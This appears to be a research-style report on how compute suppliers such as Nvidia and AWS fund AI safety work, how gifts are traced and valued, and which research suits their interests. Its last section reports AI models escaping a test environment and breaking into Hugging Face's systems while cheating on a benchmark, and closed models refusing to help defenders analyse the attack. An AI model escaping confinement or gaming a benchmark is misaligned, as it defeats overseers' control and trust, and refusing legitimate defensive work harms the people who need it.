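# Compute suppliers as sponsors of AI safety research: judging and limiting their influence on what gets studied

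## What compute sponsorship is and how it could influence safety research

Compute sponsorship is the support that companies selling computing power give to outside researchers, usually as free use of machines and sometimes as money. In artificial intelligence, these compute suppliers are firms that sell AI chips, such as Nvidia, or rent out access to them, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google and CoreWeave. Some of their support goes to AI safety research, which aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems. In October 2026, Nvidia pledged $250 million worth of computing over five years, according to Times of Oman's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026). Suppliers earn more when the world uses more AI computing, but some safety researchers ask whether the world should use less of it, or use it under tighter rules. This raises the worry that sponsorship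 biases the research, though nobody has yet measured whether compute gifts do so.

### Compute and the research that needs it

Compute is the processing power used to train, run and study AI models. The usual unit is one hour's use of one specialised chip, most often a graphics processing unit (GPU), which suits the parallel arithmetic of AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also counts software and data centres as compute. This makes sense because chips are of little use to a laboratory that cannot power, connect and maintain them. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers using examples, while inference means running the finished model to get answers. Any experiment on a model requires training or inference, and both use compute.

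Safety research covers several kinds of work. Alignment researchers look for ways to make models act as people intend. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Evaluators test what a model can do and what harm it might cause, often by red-teaming, which means deliberately searching for inputs that make it misbehave. Mathematicians try to prove general results about safe systems, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) invites them to pick a problem and start. Governance researchers study rules and limits, including how a government could check who is training very large models.

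These kinds of work need very different amounts of compute. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which funds alignment projects, orders its *Our priority research areas* roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and the need for chips tends to rise in the same order. A mathematician can prove a theorem without any. Even experimental work often needs less compute than its reputation suggests. *ThinkSafe* (2026), which presents a method for training reasoning models to be safer, ran all its experiments on two Nvidia H100 chips. The experiments in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) took about 153 GPU-hours on A100s, an older Nvidia chip. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) puts the price of reserving an eight-A100 machine from Amazon Web Services for five years at about $650,000. At that rate, which is under $2 per chip-hour,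 the *Margin Dynamics* experiments used perhaps $300 worth of compute.

Researchers need far more compute when they train a model from scratch, for instance to see how a change in the training data alters the model's behaviour. Khandelwal and colleagues measured how long this training would take for Pythia, a family of small open language models. With every optimisation they could find, four A100 chips would need 18 days to train the version with one billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The version with 6.9 billion would take the same chips 170 days, and commercial models are far larger.

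Few universities can pay for much of this. In April 2024 Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions and found that a typical respondent could use about four GPUs for days at a time, and that 85% had no budget for renting cloud compute. Renting is expensive compared with owning. The eight-chip machine that costs $650,000 to reserve costs less than $200,000 to buy. According to *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025), this is partly because cloud companies build to the security and reliability standards of online commerce, which basic research does not need.

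Besides money, large clusters require specialist engineers, whom academic groups seldom employ, according to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024). The paper adds that researchers at the big technology firms often get data-centre access free or at a discount. Grants have also become harder to win. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the share of applications the US National Science Foundation funded fell from 26% to 19% in the 2025 fiscal year. Small nonprofits pay the same cloud prices as academic groups, usually without a campus cluster to fall back on.

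### How a supplier can be tied to researchers

The most direct tie between a supplier and a researcher is a gift of hardware or cloud credits. Researchers can spend credits only on the supplier's own computing services, so credits are in-kind support, like hardware or the loan of an engineer. Even small amounts can matter. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the record of a National Science Foundation workshop, describes a university group that got most of its GPUs through industry collaborations, including $70,000 in Oracle credits. Even without agreeing to share its sponsors' views, such a group would have trouble carrying on if the collaborations ended.

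Cash gives researchers more freedom than donated compute. They can use it to pay a student, a lawyer or the participants in an interview study, or to rent chips from the sponsor's competitor. A donor can still restrict a cash grant to certain topics, but cash does not inherently favour research that uses compute.

A supplier can also pay into a pooled fund, where somebody else chooses the projects. One example is the AI Safety Fund, which is backed by large AI companies. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* includes a project at Apollo Research to build monitors that catch AI agents scheming against their users, and one at Morgan State University on cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. Pooling weakens the link between donors and particular grants, but how much is disputed. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which deals with the funding of bodies that would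 monitor AI companies, argues that company money passed through intermediary foundations may look independent yet recreate the same dependency. How much influence a donor keeps depends largely on who picks the projects and whether the fund would survive losing a large donor.

A compute supplier that owns shares in an AI company gains when the company's value rises, so it has a financial interest in what the company's safety staff publish about its models. Nvidia planned investments in five UK startups alongside its British compute pledge, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). A researcher may also own shares in a supplier, which most scientists already know they should declare as a competing interest.

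Employment is the closest tie between a compute supplier and safety researchers. Google designs AI chips, rents out compute and owns Google DeepMind. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists DeepMind's safety teams as working on interpretability, oversight and the control of misbehaving models, among other things. These researchers depend on one company for both their salaries and their machines. Safety staff at any such company also compete for chips with everyone else there. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its compute among customers, research into stronger models, and safety. Safety starts with 5% of the compute in this model. That figure is an assumption, but the competition is real, because a chip that is serving a customer can't run a safety experiment at the same time.

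### Topics, conclusions and publication

Critics who say sponsorship "biases" research may mean that it changes which topics people study, what their studies conclude, or which results they publish. Each of these claims can be true without the others and needs its own evidence, but critics often treat them as one.

Sponsors could influence which topics get studied. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) claims that corporate AI research favours work done before a model's release, such as alignment and testing, over problems that show up in use, such as bias. This skew could persist even if every alignment paper were correct and the companies published them all. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes a similar preference for technical alignment in past grant programmes, citing one from OpenAI and one from AISI. If a government funder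 such as AISI shares a company's preference, commercial interest cannot fully explain the skew.

To claim that sponsorship affects conclusions is to claim that sponsored researchers get more favourable answers to the same question, which can happen without cheating. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) compares studies of Facebook that its parent company, Meta, ran alone or with academics. In work on the platform's benefits to well-being, Meta's researchers accepted results with a p-value below 0.1, a lenient test of whether chance could explain the finding. In work on possible harm to the 2020 US election, the researchers corrected strictly for having made many comparisons. One result, a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, had a p-value of 0.015 before the correction and was not statistically significant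 after it. The strict correction is good practice, but the findings of benefits did not have to meet the same standard.

Publication bias can mislead readers even when every published paper is sound. Facebook employees published a study in which hate speech fell after the company banned several key accounts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook study of a remedy that failed. They suspect that the company tried other remedies first, but as outsiders they cannot tell.

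Of these claims, the one about topics seems the most plausible for a gift of cloud credits. A supplier that gives credits to a university and keeps no right to review the papers has little power over what they conclude or whether they are published. But credits still favour research that needs a lot of computing. They make a thousand training runs affordable and do almost nothing for a proof, a legal analysis or a set of interviews. *Studying People to Study AI* asks funders to allow for the higher costs of research with human participants, and credits can't pay participants. The effect on topics is an inference from what credits can buy, and no one has shown how far researchers respond to it. It would also be the hardest effect to spot, because comparing sponsored and independent papers on the same question can show whether their answers differ, but not which questions went unstudied.

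### Why a compute supplier differs from a drug maker

Much of the evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine, where, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues note, research funded by drug and device manufacturers routinely reports higher effectiveness. A drug maker wants its product's trial to go well, so a critic knows which result counts as favourable and can check how often sponsored studies reach it. A compute supplier, by contrast, sells an input to nearly all AI work. It gains when total use goes up, and may not much mind which model or safety method comes out ahead.

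Suppose an evaluator finds that a chatbot gives dangerous advice. The chatbot's developer may lose customers, but its chip supplier may lose nothing. If the developer responds with more training and uses a second model to monitor the first, the supplier will sell more compute than before. A supplier can therefore tolerate alarming findings about a model, which a drug maker can seldom do with such findings about its own drug. The supplier's interests are served by research whose success would let AI's use of compute keep growing (scale-compatible research), even if the research itself uses few chips.

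Some safety research could support policies that reduce chip sales. Gan cites work on monitoring chips so that governments can verify rules on large training runs, and mentions the economist Charles Jones's question of whether a tax on GPUs should pay for safety research. A persuasive argument for such a tax, or for a cap on training that monitoring made enforceable, could reduce a supplier's sales to every AI developer at once, whereas a drug maker whose product fails a trial can still sell its others.

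This interest is compatible with wanting AI to be safe, since an AI disaster would be bad for the chip business too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced the British pledge with the words "AI capability and safety must advance together". He may well have meant them, and one would also expect them from a company that does best if safety work accompanies growth rather than replacing it. Nvidia had already announced a large programme of data-centre building in Britain with CoreWeave, Microsoft and Nscale, so it is giving in a country where it also sells. Suppliers' interests also differ. Google both develops models and rents out compute, so it has a stake in findings about its own products, as a drug maker does, as well as a supplier's stake in total compute use.

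### The case for accepting the gifts

Without gifts of compute, some useful research would not happen. In the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, 66% of respondents rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines at three out of five or lower, and most would have run more expensive experiments if they had the hardware. These figures are a rough guide, because the sample was small, the survey spread by word of mouth and social media, and it did not single out safety researchers. But the loss is real, and Khandelwal and colleagues give the vision model CLIP as an example. People attributed its strong results to its training objective, and three years passed before controlled experiments showed that the objective had received too much of the credit. If more groups had been able to run such experiments, someone might have caught the error sooner.

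Besiroglu and colleagues worry especially about scrutiny. As a subfield comes to depend on compute, purely academic teams write a smaller share of its papers, and fewer outsiders can check what companies say about their models. They want academics to have more compute for interpretability, safety and security, where they expect companies to do too little. But they propose national infrastructure to provide it, so their argument supports giving researchers compute, not necessarily having suppliers give it. The argument for suppliers is that public provision is still limited. Allen and Taufer report that the pilot of the US National AI Research Resource, a shared public facility, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

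Researchers who turned down donated compute would still not be free to study whatever mattered most, because their choice of topics would be limited by the compute they had. Besiroglu and colleagues describe academics moving towards questions that need less compute and towards models that companies have trained and released. For example, after Google released its language model BERT in 2018, the number of papers studying it at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Bak-Coleman and colleagues strongly criticize industry influence but do not call for a complete separation between companies and universities, because collaboration can give academics data they could not otherwise get.

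This case is stronger if gifts of compute draw researchers away from other work than if they add new research. Imagine a field with 100 projects a year, half of them compute-intensive. If gifts make 20 more compute-intensive projects possible, the other projects fall from 50% to about 42% of the total, but there are still 50 of them. If the gifts instead draw 20 teams away from projects that need less compute, the share of those projects falls to 30%, and 20 of them never take place. A critic who looked only at the shares would see a tilt in both cases. Some displacement of research seems likely because researchers have limited time. To measure it, someone would have to count projects and ask what each team would have worked on without the gift.

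## Finding out who supplies the compute, on what terms and at what value

To work out what research a gift of compute displaced, a reader first has to know what the gift was, and the resulting paper is often a poor guide. Papers commonly name the chips used, as *ThinkSafe* does, but the make of a chip does not identify a sponsor. A group that reports using Nvidia H100s may have bought them, rented them from Amazon Web Services (AWS) or received the time free from a foundation. To find out, a reader has to trace the paper's acknowledgements to the grant, then to the programme behind it and the company whose machines were used.

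To understand a gift of compute, it helps to ask who paid for it, who chose the recipients, what they can use it for, when it expires, and what the supplier gets back. It is best to estimate the gift's value last, since it depends partly on these answers. For example, a credit that expires in March is worth little to a team that cannot hire anyone until June.

### Who paid

The Alignment Project, which AISI leads, funds only safety research, and a single grant can draw on many sources of support. The UK government's July 2025 launch announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, put the project's backing at over £15 million and promised up to £5 million in AWS cloud credits. The backers included public bodies, charities and the AI developer Anthropic. It is unclear whether the £15 million included the credits. If it did, up to a third of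 the launch budget could be spent only at AWS, or up to a quarter if the credits were additional.

OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total at £27 million when the first 60 grants were announced, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, but gives no figure for Microsoft's share. AWS may not be the only company providing compute. The Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a set of answers for applicants, mentions a compute budget with "AWS and other providers". If a paper thanks only the Alignment Project, readers can't tell whether its authors used donated compute, or who donated it.

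University records may not show compute credits. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* explains that the project pays cash to the researcher's employer. A finance office will therefore have a record of the cash. Credits can go straight into an account with the cloud company, and the researcher who holds the password may be the only person at the university who knows about them.

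In October 2026, Nvidia pledged to provide $50 million of computing a year for AI safety research in Britain through British cloud firms in its partner network, according to *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026). The company paying for the computing is therefore different from the one operating the machines. EconoTimes reported that in mid-October Nvidia had not yet settled which firms would take part or on what terms. A researcher who acknowledged only one company would leave out either the sponsor or the cloud firm, which also has an interest in the work.

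The supply chain is longer for compute donated by the foundation of Jensen Huang and his wife, Lori. Cherney reported for Reuters in May 2026, citing a filing, that the foundation was buying computing time from CoreWeave and donating it to universities and other nonprofit institutes. The filing valued the donation at $108.3 million so far. CFi.CN's *黄仁勋基金会3.5亿算力订单曝光 CoreWeave反弹潜力获关注* (2026) reports that by December the foundation had committed to $350 million of CoreWeave capacity. The foundation pays and CoreWeave runs the machines, but Nvidia makes the chips in them and owns part of CoreWeave. The foundation's wealth is in Nvidia shares. *Lori Huang's Nvidia-funded foundation gained about $2.3 billion in a day* (Borrelli, 2026) reports that the foundation gained that amount when Huang returned to the company in November.

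Borrelli adds that most of the foundation's payouts go to a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity, which makes grants from it on the donor's recommendation. In the United States the charity must publish its grants but need not reveal which donor's account each one came from. A laboratory could therefore receive money that began as Nvidia shares and see only the charity's name on the paperwork. The CoreWeave gift is easier to trace because it appeared in a filing.

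The Huang gift is general research funding. Cherney describes its purpose as science and AI research, and although some recipients may well study safety, the $108.3 million does not belong in a total for safety. Neither does Nvidia's $30 million contribution to the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which serves AI research and teaching of many kinds. That contribution is easy to mistake for safety funding because Nvidia cited it as part of its record on safe and responsible AI in a post about joining a government safety consortium, *National Institute of Standards and Technology Launches Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium*. In October 2026, about a week before the British pledge, Nvidia also promised $1 billion over five years to American science (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years*). That too is general funding, and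 it is four times the size of the British pledge.

### Who chose the recipients

The Alignment Project partly separates funding research from choosing it. In the first round, the AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI researchers, known as research sponsors, judged the initial proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the strength of the team, and 101 advanced. The sponsors then helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans but did not sit on the panel that assessed the final versions because, according to AISI, a sponsor who has helped write a proposal may become its advocate.

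Most of the selection happened at the first stage. About seven in eight applicants dropped out before the independent panel saw any applications, while 60 of the 101 finalists won grants. Anyone who suspects the project of favouring certain topics should first examine that stage and the research priorities that guided it.

*The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), also allows each funder in the coalition to review and score applications by its own criteria in the second stage. This could be harmless, as when a charity has to check that an applicant is the kind of organisation it may fund. But it could also let a cloud company steer its credits towards projects it likes, and an outsider cannot tell from a list of winners whether that happened. An applicant can ask AISI which funders scored the proposal and what criteria they used.

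Advisers have influence at an earlier point. The AI Security Institute asks its expert advisers to guide the project's direction and research focus. Most of them are university professors, but one of the seven, Sydney Levine, was a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Google does not back the project, so checking only the funders would miss this connection to a compute supplier. The connection is weak, since one adviser in seven can hardly set an agenda alone.

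Nvidia kept more of the choice for itself in Britain. When it announced the gift, it also named the subject of the research and the main recipients, which are Imperial College London and two new laboratories, BOLD, led by Oxford, and SOFAIR, led by University College London. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) gives the main subjects as the security of foundation models (large general-purpose models) and the safety of robots, within a programme on AI agents (systems that act with some independence). Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026) reports that how the gift would be divided between the laboratories was still undecided at the time of the announcement. A week later, Carrillo reports, Imperial had given no details of which projects or departments would benefit. If the universities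 now choose projects freely within those subjects, Nvidia's influence will come from having picked the subjects, but it will have much more influence if it approves each project.

A funder can leave the final choice to chance. The UK government's *Cloud access call* offers cloud credits to 20 projects, chosen by ballot from all the applicants who meet its conditions. A supplier cannot use a ballot to favour projects it likes, though whoever writes the conditions still decides who may enter. A weak project has the same chance as an excellent one, but this matters less for a small grant of credits than it would for a million pounds.

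The US National Science Foundation, a public body, stands between NAIRR's suppliers and its researchers. This protects against a supplier's preferences, but other inequalities remain. Allen and Taufer report that between 2014 and 2023 researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of the users of America's shared academic computing and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. In September 2026 the foundation awarded $35 million for a centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, that is working out how a permanent NAIRR will operate. The centre's decisions will affect how much say a contributing company has.

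### What recipients can do with the gift, and for how long

The Alignment Project's cash grants are fairly flexible. They run from £50,000 to £1 million and can cover salaries, travel, data and computing. They can't cover lobbying, or equipment meant mainly for use after the project ends. The equipment rule is reasonable for a short grant, but it means a team can rent chips and can't buy a cluster to keep. When the grant ends, the team has to find a new way to pay for compute. This benefits suppliers of rented computing, though as far as anyone knows they had nothing to do with the rule.

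AISI states no preference between theory and experiment for the project, and it accepts non-technical proposals that fit its priorities. One of the first grants went to the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who will study how rules and incentives could keep advanced AI under control. Their work probably needs few chips. Another went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are testing a more predictable way of training models "at meaningful scale" and will need many more. Theory could evidently compete for money in a programme that also offered compute credits. Both projects are among a handful that AISI picked to show the range, so they don't indicate how common each kind is. Someone could count that from the full list of grants, which AISI has published.

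AISI's agenda has narrower aims. AISI asks how to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Both questions assume that people will keep building such systems. Research on whether to build fewer of them, or to limit the compute that goes into them, would be hard to fit under either question.

Funding terms may also limit publication. When applicants asked whether they would need approval to publish, AISI answered that restrictions would depend on the funder and the project, and that work backed by venture capital might involve commercially sensitive information. It advised them to clarify any requirements with the funder before releasing results. Two papers from the same programme may therefore have been subject to different restrictions, and a reader would need to check the grant agreement for each.

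Schemes that suppliers run themselves tend to have tighter conditions. Safety researchers at universities can apply to the AWS Cloud Credit for Research programme, which is open to all fields. AWS limits it to projects with a definite end that build cloud-hosted services, software or tools, or that move a research process or open data to the cloud. Workshops and tutorials also qualify. The programme does not support ongoing research or the general running of a laboratory. Applicants must belong to an accredited research institution, which seems to exclude many of the small nonprofits that do safety work.

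Suppose a university team has spent two years studying how language models represent false statements and needs only more chips to continue. Under these terms it would have a poor case, and a better one if it proposed to build a public benchmark for deception and host it on AWS. Both projects could be good safety research, but the benchmark would still be running on AWS after the credits were gone, and somebody would have to either pay to keep it there or move it elsewhere.

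AI developers offer a different kind of credit, called API credits, which pay for sending questions to a company's models over the internet and receiving the answers. OpenAI's external safety fellowship provides them along with a monthly stipend and compute support, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*. API credits suit red-teaming but not interpretability research, which needs the model itself, and OpenAI's fellows get no access to its internal systems. The Alignment Project now offers API credits as well, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, although it is closed to applications and the institute does not expect to run a similar programme in 2026.

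Expiry dates deserve more attention than they get. AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly and six to 24 months for the programme in general. When it took questions in August 2025, it had not yet explained how it would allocate the AWS credits. A team that receives credits at the start of a six-month project may spend half that time hiring someone and preparing data. If the credits lapse when the project ends, the team will be tempted to run whatever is ready, which may not be the experiment it proposed. The same problem could arise on a larger scale with Nvidia's $50 million a year. If universities cannot carry unused time forward, a slow first year will mean that some of the $250 million never reaches researchers.

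### What the supplier gets back

Suppliers hope for goodwill and more customers. When the British government launched the Alignment Project, it called trust one of the largest barriers to the adoption of AI and said it expected alignment research to remove that barrier. Wider adoption would mean more business for AWS.

Nvidia may benefit more directly from the Huang foundation's gift. It put $2 billion into CoreWeave in January 2026, becoming the company's second-largest shareholder at the time. It had also signed a $6.3 billion agreement to buy any cloud capacity that CoreWeave failed to sell to customers. The gift would reduce what Nvidia has to buy under that agreement only if the foundation bought hours that CoreWeave could not have sold to someone else.

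The second possibility looks more likely. According to CFi.CN, CoreWeave had $132.5 billion of contracted revenue still to come at the end of September, which suggests that it has few idle machines. The foundation's whole $350 million commitment is less than 3% of the revenue that CoreWeave expects for 2026 alone, so it would do little to prop up the company. The tie is still worth declaring, including Nvidia's plan to give some recipients free help from its engineers, which a recipient could overlook. An engineer who helps set up an experiment can learn a lot about the research and will naturally recommend tools they know.

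Nvidia's return in Britain is mostly indirect. According to Nvidia, its data-centre programme there with partners involves up to £11 billion of investment and up to 120,000 of its chips. The programme needs a welcoming government and trained people, and a gift to leading universities could help with both. Nvidia also planned to invest in five British startups alongside the pledge. Those investments should not count as safety funding, because EconoTimes describes the startups as businesses in biology, quantum computing, forecasting and the improvement of algorithms.

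In Nvidia's deal with Safe Superintelligence (SSI), by contrast, the supplier's return is part of the contract. Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI, co-founded SSI in 2024 with the single aim of building a safe superintelligence. In July 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had invested in SSI, which would use Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems to increase its compute about tenfold. Nvidia gets a stake in SSI and a large user of its latest chips. The two companies will also work together on Nvidia's current and future computing platforms. Nvidia saw some of SSI's closely guarded research before committing to the deal.

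Nvidia's support for SSI is better classed as a commercial investment in an AI developer than as safety funding, even though SSI says that safety is its whole purpose. Nvidia made a similar investment when it joined the $1.1 billion first funding round of another startup, Ineffable Intelligence (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Huang Foundation Donates $108M CoreWeave Compute for AI Research*). If SSI's researchers found that their approach was unsafe at large scale, Nvidia could lose much of its investment and a customer, so it shares SSI's interest in what they find.

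### What 100,000 chip-hours are worth

Announcements usually give the value of donated compute as a sum of money, but that figure can mean several things. For example, a cloud company might give a university group 100,000 chip-hours, enough to train the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia about six times at the speed Khandelwal and colleagues measured on A100 chips. The prices below are assumptions chosen to illustrate the method.

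| What is being valued | Assumption | Value |
|---|---|---|
| List price | The company advertises the chips at $4 an hour | $400,000 |
| Supplier's cost when the chips stand idle | Electricity, cooling and support come to $0.30 an hour | $30,000 |
| What the recipient would have paid in cash | The group would have bought 30,000 hours from a cheaper rival at $2 an hour | $60,000 |

The company could truthfully announce a gift worth $400,000 at list price that cost it $30,000 and saved the university $60,000. List price is the easiest of these figures to check, but it usually makes the gift look largest, since large customers rarely pay it. It is useful mainly for comparing two gifts from the same supplier at the same time.

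The supplier's cost shows how much the company gave up, and it depends heavily on whether the chips really were idle. If paying customers were waiting for them, the company lost those sales, and the gift may have cost it $200,000 or more. If it bought chips specially for the university, their purchase price counts as well. Khandelwal and colleagues priced the eight-chip machine at just under $200,000. If it runs without a break for five years, that works out at about 57 cents per chip-hour, or $57,000 for 100,000 chip-hours, excluding electricity.

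The recipient's figure is closest to the gift's cash value, but it can mislead a reader judging influence. Most of the academics whom Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed had no cloud budget. They would probably have bought no hours, so by this measure a gift to them would be worth nothing. Yet such a group depends completely on its sponsor, while a rich laboratory that would have bought all 100,000 hours anyway could carry on without the gift. A reader can judge dependence better from the share of a project's compute that came from the supplier, and from whether the project could have gone ahead without it.

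The Huang foundation bought the compute it gave, so there was an actual price. But the total doesn't show how many hours the universities received, and the buyer and seller were connected. The number of hours in Nvidia's British pledge is unknown. At the assumed list price of $4 an hour, $50 million a year would keep about 1,400 chips running continuously. At $2 it would keep about 2,900 running, which is still under 2.5% of the 120,000 chips that Nvidia and its partners plan to install in the country.

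## Sorting safety research by what it means for a compute supplier

Tracing a gift shows who paid for research, but judging the supplier's influence also requires knowing which research the supplier would have wanted. Unless critics settle that first, they can find bias in almost any list of grants, which makes their claim impossible to test. They could read grants for experiments on large models as an attempt to increase demand for chips, and grants for mathematics as a way to keep researchers busy with something harmless.

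### Two questions to ask about a project

A reader can sort most safety research by asking whether the work needs a lot of compute and whether its success would let AI's use of compute keep growing.

Answering the first question requires adding up chip-hours and deciding how many count as a lot. One possible threshold is 672 GPU-hours, which is what the typical academic in the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues could get from four GPUs in a week. Most academic groups would need help with a project that takes much more than that. The *Margin Dynamics* experiments took 153 GPU-hours, well below the threshold, while training the one-billion-parameter version of Pythia takes about 1,700, which is above it. The threshold will change as chips improve, because an H100 does more computation in an hour than the older A100.

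The second question calls for judgement. One way to answer it is to imagine that the research fully succeeds and that developers and governments act on it. The research is scale-compatible if developers could then keep building larger models and running more of them, without any developer having to stop, wait or buy fewer chips.

| | Success would let compute use keep growing | Success could support limits on compute |
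|---|---|---|
| Needs a lot of compute | Interpretability of large models; training methods in which AI supervises AI | Tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Needs little compute | Mathematical theory of alignment | Research on caps or taxes on training; methods of tracking chips |

Interpretability researchers record a model's internal activity as it processes text, and often train a second network to break that activity into parts a person can recognise. One chip is enough to study a small model, but a commercial model may need many chips just to run. If this work succeeded, developers could check a model for hidden aims before release and would have one less reason to hold it back.

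Developers use AI to supervise AI because people can't read everything that models write. In constitutional AI, a method from the developer Anthropic, a model judges answers against a written list of principles, and its judgements replace many of the human ratings in training. Supervision can also continue after release. If a monitor checks everything an AI agent does and uses a fifth as much compute as the agent, the job takes 20% more compute. Few kinds of safety research are more attractive to a compute supplier, although the monitor may still catch failures that nothing else would.

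Proving when a trained system will keep to its intended goal takes almost no chips, but a proof that gave developers a design they could trust at any size would remove one of the main arguments for stopping AI development. Research on limits to compute, such as work on a GPU tax or on the chip-location methods that the US Congress has been debating, also needs few chips, and its success could reduce suppliers' sales.

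The two questions also separate two ways a gift could bias research. Credits favour compute-intensive work whatever the supplier wants, but they do not favour scale-compatible work, because a credit buys as many hours for a dangerous-capability test as for interpretability. If sponsored research avoided the subject of limits on scale, the more likely cause would be someone's choice of topics or recipients.

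Suppliers have much more money at stake in the second question, because safety researchers buy very little compute. Even Nvidia's British pledge would probably use only a small fraction of the chips that the company and its partners plan to install in Britain. A policy that slowed AI's growth would affect demand for all the rest of those chips.

### Cases that are hard to place

A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model can, for example, break into a computer system or help someone make a biological weapon. Evaluators repeat each task many times, because an ability that shows up once in fifty attempts can still do harm. Running 200 tasks 50 times each, at ten minutes on one chip per attempt, would take about 1,700 GPU-hours, and a large model would need several chips at once.

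A supplier might therefore welcome such tests because they use compute, but worry about bad results. The risk to the supplier depends on the rule attached to the test. Anthropic wants mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model before release. Under a rule like that, a model that proved dangerous would be released late, and its developer would probably respond with more training, while a model that proved harmless would go on sale with official clearance. The tests would threaten suppliers far more if a bad result stopped every developer from training anything larger. The table places these tests with research that could support limits because they can provide a reason to stop training larger models, although most individual tests will not.

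Theory is hard to place for a different reason, because nobody knows the answer before doing the work. A mathematician trying to prove that a training method is safe may instead prove that no method of that type can be, which would be an argument for limits. Bergemann and Morris, the economists with an Alignment Project grant, might recommend a cap on training, or a liability scheme that leaves developers free to grow. It makes sense to classify a project by its aim, since that is all a sponsor can see when choosing projects. A study that codes papers this way will need a category for unclear cases.

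Chip tracking could increase a supplier's sales, even though it looks like the clearest threat to them, because a government that can check where chips are may allow exports it would otherwise refuse. Tracking also shows only where a chip is, and enforcing a cap on training would require knowing what the chip was doing. Export controls reduce the number of permitted buyers, but while demand exceeds supply, a manufacturer can sell the same chips to somebody else. It would not have that option under a cap or tax that applied to every developer.

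### Where suppliers disagree

Suppliers share an interest in the growth of AI, but they don't all gain from the same models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download and run it, while the developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), a chip maker such as Nvidia benefits from every additional model that creates demand for chips, but successful open models could reduce the profit margins of OpenAI and Anthropic, which mostly sell access to closed ones.

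This gives suppliers different reasons to care about safety topics. Some researchers try to build safeguards that survive when a user retrains an open model, and others show how easily a user can strip such safeguards out. A company that gains from open models would prefer the first kind of result, while a company with a large stake in a closed developer might prefer the second. Both topics are compatible with growth in compute, so the table would not show this difference, and a reader has to look at what each sponsor owns and sells.

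Ownership is still a poor guide to what a supplier will say in public. On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter supporting open-weight models. Google and OpenAI added their names that weekend, though both offer mostly closed models. Anthropic did not sign, but Amazon did, and State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) describes Amazon as Anthropic's largest investor. Amazon also rents out machines that customers use to run open models, so it has an interest on each side, and signing a general letter commits it to little. Nvidia has mixed interests too, since it sells chips to nearly everyone and owns part of Safe Superintelligence, which guards its research closely.

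### Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia has published an agenda that largely shows what it would like safety researchers to work on. On 27 July 2026, three days after the letter, it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies and other organisations that build and share open tools for securing AI. The timing was political as well as technical, since the White House was then considering limits on access to Chinese open models, according to Semafor's *Nvidia launches new security initiative for open-source AI* (2026).

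The alliance's main example is a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Earlier that month, according to Axios, OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Hugging Face asked commercial closed models to help analyse the attack, but they refused because the material looked dangerous. The company then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines. According to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*, the model analysed more than 17,000 actions and helped contain the intrusion.

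NVIDIA therefore argues that policymakers should treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". It says blanket restrictions would weaken defenders and concentrate power in a few closed providers. It accepts that people can misuse open models and remove their safeguards, but says closed models carry risks too. It wants both kinds to exist, along with rigorous evaluation and clear rules against malicious use.

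The incident shows only that a defender needed an open model on a day when the closed ones refused to help. Closed providers could also fix that problem by giving vetted defenders special access, and one successful defence doesn't show how often attackers gain from the same models. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones* notes that attackers can use powerful open models without refusals. It adds that running a model oneself takes considerable GPU capacity and skill, which Hugging Face has and most corporate security teams lack.

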